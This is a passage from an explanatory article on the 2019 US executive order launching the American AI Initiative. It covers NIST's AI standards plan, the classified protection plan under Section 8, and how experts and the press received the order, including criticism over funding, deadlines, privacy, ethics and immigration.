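Section 6(d) gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST, 180 days to produce a plan for the role of federal agencies in developing AI standards and "related tools", such as test methods and datasets. The plan had to cover three subjects:

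- the government's priority needs for AI standards
- the standards bodies that federal agencies should seek to join, with the aim of supporting American technical leadership
- the opportunities for American leadership in AI standards, and the challenges to it

NIST asked the public for information, held a workshop and published a draft for comment, according to NIST's page on the project. It submitted the final version, *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019), on August 9, 2019, one day before the deadline.

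The plan covers federal participation in standards work and does not set any standards for AI systems. Private bodies write most American standards by consensus, and companies can usually choose whether to follow them. Federal agencies contribute expertise and explain what they need. For example, NIST developed methods for testing what rescue robots could do, and a committee of ASTM International, a private standards organization, was turning those methods into formal standards. Agencies can later refer to finished standards in contracts or regulations, and a 1995 law generally requires them to use private consensus standards instead of writing their own.

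On the first required subject, NIST named nine areas that need standards: terminology, data, human interaction, metrics, networking, performance testing, safety, risk management and trustworthiness. Trustworthiness includes accuracy, security and explainability (how well people can understand why a system produced a result). NIST found that standards for trustworthiness were much less developed than those for subjects such as communications. There was broad agreement that standards should take account of ethics, but NIST doubted whether the science was ready to support such standards. A standard written too early can lock in poor technology, while one written too late may fail because companies have already built their products around something else.

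The order asked NIST to identify standards bodies for agencies to join. NIST did so only in part, and its plan "intentionally does not single out any individual" organization for priority. NIST explained that federal policy leaves the choice to each agency and that new standards projects kept appearing. The plan instead says agencies should favor efforts that are open, inclusive and based on consensus, and whose standards do not become trade barriers. Agencies can then choose among four levels of involvement: monitoring a project, participating in it, influencing it through expertise and close contacts, or leading it. These criteria may well stay useful longer than a list would, but the plan does not rank organizations for agencies to join. NIST nevertheless told Congress in 2022 that the plan had addressed the identification of standards bodies.

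NIST warned that some governments challenge American leadership by managing standards centrally and using them to favor their own industries. If Americans stayed out of standards development, the resulting standards could put American companies at a disadvantage.

The plan ends by recommending that the government coordinate its standards work better, fund research into measuring trustworthiness, work more closely with companies and universities, and promote American priorities abroad. The first recommendation is the most specific and calls for a federal AI standards coordinator and a career path that rewards staff for standards work.

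According to NIST's *A Report to Congress* (March 1, 2022), Elham Tabassi, a senior NIST official, became the coordinator, and a working group of federal agencies began in April 2021. NIST had also started research on bias, security and explainability. Other agencies made slower progress. Nearly all of those that answered a questionnaire considered AI relevant to their work, but their direct participation in AI standards was "minimal". Some wanted to do more but lacked the resources. The government was still reviewing options for the career path.

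By then Congress had given NIST, in a defense law for fiscal 2021, the larger task of developing a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI. NIST released it in January 2023. Like the 2019 plan, the framework addressed trustworthiness and risk, but its legal basis was the statute rather than the order.

### The plan to protect the American advantage

Section 8 of the order builds on the National Security Presidential Memorandum that Trump signed the same day, "Protecting the United States Advantage in Artificial Intelligence and Related Critical Technologies". The president's national security adviser had to organize the writing of an action plan, in coordination with the OSTP director and the officials who received the memorandum. The plan was due to the president within 120 days, by June 11, 2019, and could be classified in full or in part.

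Once the president approved the plan, every agency that had received the memorandum had to carry it out. The order does not name these agencies, and they may differ from the implementing agencies, which Section 2 makes responsible for developing and carrying out a protection plan. Section 8 instead puts the national security adviser in charge of drafting it.

The plan, which the public might never see, applied to "all AI-related activities" of the agencies concerned, including their work under the rest of the order. It could therefore have restricted, for example, which datasets an agency opened to researchers under Section 5 or which foreign partners it worked with under Section 4. There is no public evidence that it did either.

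Neither the memorandum's full text nor the action plan appears to be public, and there appears to be no public confirmation that the president received the plan on time or approved it. Because the plan could be classified, the lack of a public record doesn't show whether it was completed in secret or abandoned.

The memorandum left so little public trace that a later administration overlooked it or chose not to count it. In October 2024, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024) called a new Biden directive the "first-ever National Security Memorandum (NSM) on Artificial Intelligence". Trump had signed a presidential directive on AI and national security more than five years earlier. Biden's was the first only if one goes strictly by the name, since Trump's was a National Security *Presidential* Memorandum and also covered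 related technologies.

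## How the order was announced and first received

The White House promoted the American AI Initiative as a way to keep the United States ahead in AI. Most experts who commented in the first weeks approved of its priorities, but many complained that it came with no new money. The order's text supports that complaint but not some others, such as the claim that the order set no timeline.

### The announcement

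In his State of the Union address on February 5, 2019, Trump asked Congress for an infrastructure bill that would include "investments in the cutting-edge industries of the future". That phrase was the speech's only link to the initiative, and he never mentioned AI, according to the White House transcript, *Remarks by President Trump in State of the Union Address* (2019). But The Register's *Prez Trump orders Uncle Sam to step up AI efforts* (2019) reported that he had stressed the importance of emerging technologies, "especially neural networks".

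Technology companies and universities had been pressing for a national strategy. In December 2018 the White House invited the heads of Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Qualcomm to share ideas (O'Brien, 2019, *Trump calls for investment in artificial intelligence*, Associated Press).

On Sunday, February 10, officials gave reporters a summary of the order but not the final text, according to Axios' *Trump to lay out an AI plan* (2019), so some people judged the order before seeing its deadlines. Wendy Anderson, a manager at the AI company SparkCognition, told Axios that an order without "details, deadlines, and funding" might be worse than none. The final text set deadlines but provided no funding.

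Trump signed the order the next day in the Oval Office, according to a photo caption in Texas Public Radio's *President Trump Signs Order To Spur Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The White House published an article and a fact sheet about it the same day, and Wired ran an op-ed by Michael Kratsios, then the president's deputy assistant for technology policy.

The op-ed, which the White House excerpted as *Why the U.S. Needs a Strategy for AI* (2019), begins with a federal commission that studied automation in 1964. Kratsios argued that the country had met that challenge and now had to act on AI, which could bring autonomous cars, industrial robots and software for diagnosing disease. He also wrote of "winning the race for AI", a phrase quoted in Fox Business' *Unpacking Trump's 'American AI Initiative'*, though the order never describes AI as a race.

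On February 12 the Department of Defense released a summary of its AI strategy. Cornillie, the Bloomberg Government analyst, described it as effectively the national security part of the initiative. But Patrick Shanahan, then deputy secretary of defense, had approved the classified version in June 2018, before the order was issued, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon unveils strategy for military adoption of artificial intelligence* (2019).

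The strategy calls for the armed forces to adopt AI faster, with a new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center leading the work. Unlike the order, it names China and Russia as rivals, and it makes "military ethics and AI safety" one of its main areas. The Center for Public Integrity's *Pentagon spells out its rationale for embracing artificial intelligence* noted that thousands of Google employees had protested the company's work on Project Maven, a military program for analyzing drone video, and that Google had decided to withdraw. Cornillie wrote that the Pentagon now pledged to use AI solely for defensive purposes. That pledge is hard to reconcile with the summary, which lists "prevail on future battlefields" among its aims.

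### The White House's "five key areas"

The White House article divides the initiative into "five key areas of emphasis". The order has five principles and six objectives but does not list these areas, which correspond most closely to the five sections that assign tasks.

| Key area in the White House article | Section with the tasks | Principles | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investing in AI research and development | 4 | (a) | (a) |
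| Unleashing AI resources | 5 | (a), indirectly | (b) |
| Setting AI governance standards | 6 | (b), (d) | (c), (d) |
| Building the AI workforce | 7 | (c) | (e) |
| International engagement and protecting the American advantage | 8, on protection only | (e) | (f), part of (a) |

Some commentators attributed the five areas to the order itself. Wei-Haas (2019) did so in National Geographic's *What the new artificial intelligence initiative does—and doesn't—mean*, as did William Carter, a technology policy specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), in CSIS's *The American AI Initiative*. Carter also described a section on international engagement, which the order does not have.

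The publicity went further than the text on three points.

The most important difference between the White House's announcement and the order concerns technical standards. The White House article says NIST will lead "the development of appropriate technical standards" for AI systems, but Section 6(d) of the order has NIST lead the development of a *plan* for how federal agencies will take part in standards work. The article also lists six qualities that the standards should support. Three (reliable, robust and trustworthy) come from Section 6(d), while "secure, portable, and interoperable" do not. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Is Accelerating America's Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), says NIST will lead work on "technical and safety standards", although Section 6(d) does not mention safety.

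The fact sheet also describes the president as "directing regulatory agencies to establish guidance" on AI. The order assigns that guidance to OMB and requires regulators only to plan how they will follow it.

The third difference is who benefits from federal data. The article promises better access for "America's" AI experts, researchers and industries, while Section 5 of the order refers to the "non-Federal AI research community" without limiting it to Americans.

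Journalists repeated some of these claims. The Washington Times (2019) reported that NIST would lead the development of technical and safety standards, and VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* (2019) said NIST, OSTP and other offices would draft them. INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, made a different mistake in its notice *AI technology gets boost from executive order* (2019), which said the order "offers more funding".

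### Support for the priorities

Carter called the order's priorities "spot on" and thought the order could become the Trump administration's most significant policy achievement. He particularly liked that it went beyond research to cover data, computing, training and regulation. He was not a neutral judge of the priorities, since, as he noted, they matched those in a CSIS report from the year before.

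Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who had advised President Obama, told MIT Technology Review that the initiative had "all of the right elements", according to Dice (2019). He said the critical test was whether the administration would follow through.

Steve Harris of Dell EMC Federal, which sells technology to the government, valued the order for the authority it gave agencies. He told Cornillie that some agencies did not "feel empowered" to work on AI and that their managers needed a mandate as well as money. The order did provide such a mandate, because managers at research agencies could now cite a presidential instruction to treat AI as a priority.

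Representative Pete Olson, a Texas Republican who co-chaired the congressional AI caucus, said in a post reproduced by CIO Dive (2019) that he was "encouraged". He said that investing heavily in AI was an investment in national security and competitiveness. BSA, a trade group for software companies, also welcomed the order's attention to research, government data and training.

### The dispute over money

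Amir Husain, the chief executive of SparkCognition, correctly complained to Cornillie that there was "not a mention of a single cent in new funding". Darrell West of the Brookings Institution predicted that the initiative would probably "fall flat" without more money for research, training and infrastructure. Erik Brynjolfsson, a management professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told O'Brien that American AI research led the world but that other countries, especially China, were investing more aggressively and closing the gap.

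Daniel Castro, director of the Center for Data Innovation, welcomed the order and expected it to help American companies. But he argued that redirecting existing funds would not make it "transformative", and he wanted the administration to ask Congress for large funding increases.

*Trump's Artificial Intelligence Initiative Needs to Show Us the Money* (Vanian, 2019), published in Fortune, compared the order with plans abroad. France had promised nearly $1.85 billion by 2022 and the United Kingdom $1.3 billion over several years, while China wanted a $150 billion AI industry by 2030. The Chinese figure is a target for industry size, so it can't be compared with the two government budgets.

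VentureBeat went further and claimed that most countries with AI policies had matched or nearly matched US research funding, or exceeded it. One of its examples was Canada's five-year strategy, worth about $94 million, but US agencies had spent more than ten times that on unclassified AI research in 2015 alone. Comparisons like this set other countries' new programs against an order with no new money and leave out existing US spending.

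Still, Tae Wan Kim, who studied AI and business ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, told Vanian that researchers look for specific sums to judge whether grants may become available. Dustin Hillard, the chief technology officer of the security company eSentire, said in TechTarget's *Trump's AI executive order glosses over data privacy, funding* (2019) that agencies might adopt proven AI tools at no net cost, but new applications would need investment.

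The administration answered that only Congress can appropriate money. Carter replied that the White House could still direct agencies to put existing money and staff into AI. He argued that if it could find $5 billion for a border wall without Congress, it could find "a few billion" for AI.

Carter was right that the president has some room to act. Section 4 already requires research agencies to take the AI priority into account when planning their use of funds for fiscal 2020, and to consider administrative steps to increase their focus on AI in 2019. But agencies can redirect money only within the limits that Congress sets, so "a few billion" looks optimistic. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, wrote in JURIST's *President Trump and the Myth of American AI* (2019) that agencies such as the National Science Foundation have some discretion, but any significant investment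 would have to come from Congress.

Mark Muro of Brookings therefore saw the order mainly as a signal to Congress, according to Herold's (2019) Education Week article, *Trump Calls for New AI Workforce-Development Efforts, But Offers No New Money*. On the day of the signing, the National Security Institute (2019) at George Mason University collected reactions from thirteen experts. One of them, former CIA adviser Geof Kahn, suggested watching the president's March budget request. That request proposed only a slight increase in funding for core AI research.

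### Deadlines and leadership

VentureBeat also complained, wrongly, that the initiative lacked "a firm timeline for implementation". Cornillie counted eleven directives with time limits of 90 to 180 days.

The order's deadlines mostly call for documents. Bryan Smith, a former budget director of the House intelligence committee, praised the order as an impressive "plan for the plan", then corrected himself to a plan for several plans. Cornillie was less impressed and noted that the order had no long-term milestones for judging success. Kate Crawford, co-director of the AI Now Institute at New York University, which studies AI's social effects, told O'Brien that AI policy needs a detailed plan or "it's going to run off the road".

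Cornillie also found that some tasks restated existing policy, such as the duty to consider improvements to the data that AI researchers most want. The text supports this, since Section 5 ties the duty to a goal in the president's March 2018 management agenda. Opening government data to AI researchers had been federal policy since at least October 2016, under Obama.

Carter worried most about who would lead the work. The order relies on the National Science and Technology Council, which OSTP effectively runs, and he doubted that OSTP had enough influence or presidential attention to manage dozens of offices. He warned that the strategy might have "little heft" without the support of someone close to Trump.

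The order's text partly supports this doubt. OSTP and the Select Committee can coordinate agencies and receive their plans, but the order gives them no power to punish an agency that does nothing. However, Carter did not discuss OMB, which shares much of the work and has more influence over agencies through the budget.

Calo was harsher and called the order "mostly rhetoric". He argued that presidents have limited control over agencies because Congress creates them and writes the laws that bind them, which is why the order so often includes phrases such as "as appropriate". His argument explains the order's weakest duties well, but his claim that it accomplished nothing "of substance" was too strong, since the order led to NIST's standards plan and OMB's guidance to regulators.

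### Workers and schools

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, saw several positive steps in the order. But he told The Washington Times that it treated AI's effect on workers "almost as an after-thought" and left retraining to existing federal programs. Section 7 indeed creates no new programs.

Muro and Kim wanted more for people who lose their jobs to automation. The order calls for training so that workers can use AI and benefit from it, but it does not mention unemployment or displaced workers.

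Educators welcomed the attention and asked how the order would work in practice. Tess Posner, who ran AI4ALL, a nonprofit that teaches AI to high school students, told Herold that schools needed standards, resources for teachers and career pathways, all of which would take new money. Aileen Owens, the technology director of a school district near Pittsburgh, wanted support for teacher training and partnerships with universities and employers. Tara Chklovski, the head of the education nonprofit Iridescent, warned that American children would be at a disadvantage if schools did not teach them the principles of AI.

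The order does little to meet these requests. Its list of fellowship and training programs starts at high school, so it mostly leaves out younger children. The one item on curricula encourages schools and colleges to use AI in their courses to personalize learning, which is different from teaching students how AI works.

### Privacy, ethics and bias

TechTarget reported that the order neglected data privacy while directing agencies to share government data with private companies. Hillard warned that data without names might not stay anonymous, because future algorithms could be used to identify the people in the records.

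The charge that the order neglects privacy is unfair. The word "privacy" appears eleven times, including twice in official titles. Agencies must consult their privacy officials before opening more data and must consider the risks of combining datasets, which is close to Hillard's concern. The order relies on existing law and creates no new privacy right or standard. Only Congress could pass a comprehensive federal privacy law, and Jamie Nafziger, a partner at the law firm Dorsey & Whitney, pointed out that the country had none and that states had begun to pass their own privacy laws.

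Critics of the order's approach to ethics had a stronger case. The words "ethics" and "bias" do not appear in the order, although The Washington Times reported that it called for "ethics rules". Andrea Little Limbago, a social scientist at the data security company Virtru, argued in the National Security Institute collection that the order should have dealt more specifically with ethical issues, biases and attacks that use AI. Its only provision on attacks is a general objective that technical standards should "minimize vulnerability to attacks from malicious actors".

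Crawford told IEEE Spectrum, in comments quoted by VentureBeat, that she doubted the order's "passing mention" of protections would lead to serious safeguards. She also objected to a focus on industry "at the expense of a broader democratic process". The order did more than mention protections in passing, because it required OMB's guidance to regulators to uphold civil liberties and privacy. It also gave the public two formal chances to comment, on federal data and on the draft of that guidance. But it did not require anyone to test AI systems for discrimination or to study the harm they cause.

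### China, allies and immigration

The order does not mention China. Officials avoided reporters' questions about China during the Sunday briefing, according to Axios. The order refers four times to "strategic competitors", and few readers doubted that China was the main one. CIO Dive connected the wording to the administration's accusations that China stole American intellectual property, which the administration had also used to justify tariffs.

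Some supporters worried about what protection from rivals might involve. Zach Graves, head of policy at the Lincoln Network, feared that the action plan under Section 8 would become an excuse for heavy regulation. The Commerce Department was already considering export controls on AI, and Graves compared them to the failed controls on encryption in the 1990s. The order neither requires nor rules out export controls, because it leaves the choice of measures to the plan.

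Carter thought the order said too little about working with allies, such as Japan on robotics or Canada and the United Kingdom on machine learning. The order mentions partners and allies three times, in the opening policy statement, the objective on research investment and the section on research funding. The funding section requires research agencies to "explore opportunities for collaboration" with a long list of outside parties, ending with foreign partners. None of the order's tasks deals only with allies. Carter also wanted the United States to lead international talks on governing AI. The order does not mention such talks, though it does aim to develop international standards.

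The order contains no provision on immigration or visas, which was a larger omission for people who hired researchers. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, called for 10,000 new visas for AI specialists. VentureBeat, citing an editorial in Wired, reported that nearly two-thirds of the institute's research scientists came from abroad. The order directs agencies to prefer American citizens for AI fellowships and training where the law allows. Calo considered this out of touch with engineering departments that depend on foreign students and faculty.

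Calo also objected to the phrase "American AI". He argued that AI is a set of techniques that researchers in many countries developed, and that its recent revival owed much to French and Canadian scientists. This is a little unfair to the order, which uses the phrase only before another noun, as in "American AI industries" and "American AI researchers". "American" there describes the industries and researchers, not the technology itself. His larger concern was that treating AI as a contest between nations makes it seem reasonable to restrict the exchange of scientific ideas. That concern does not depend on the phrase, and it applies at least as well to Kratsios's talk of a race.
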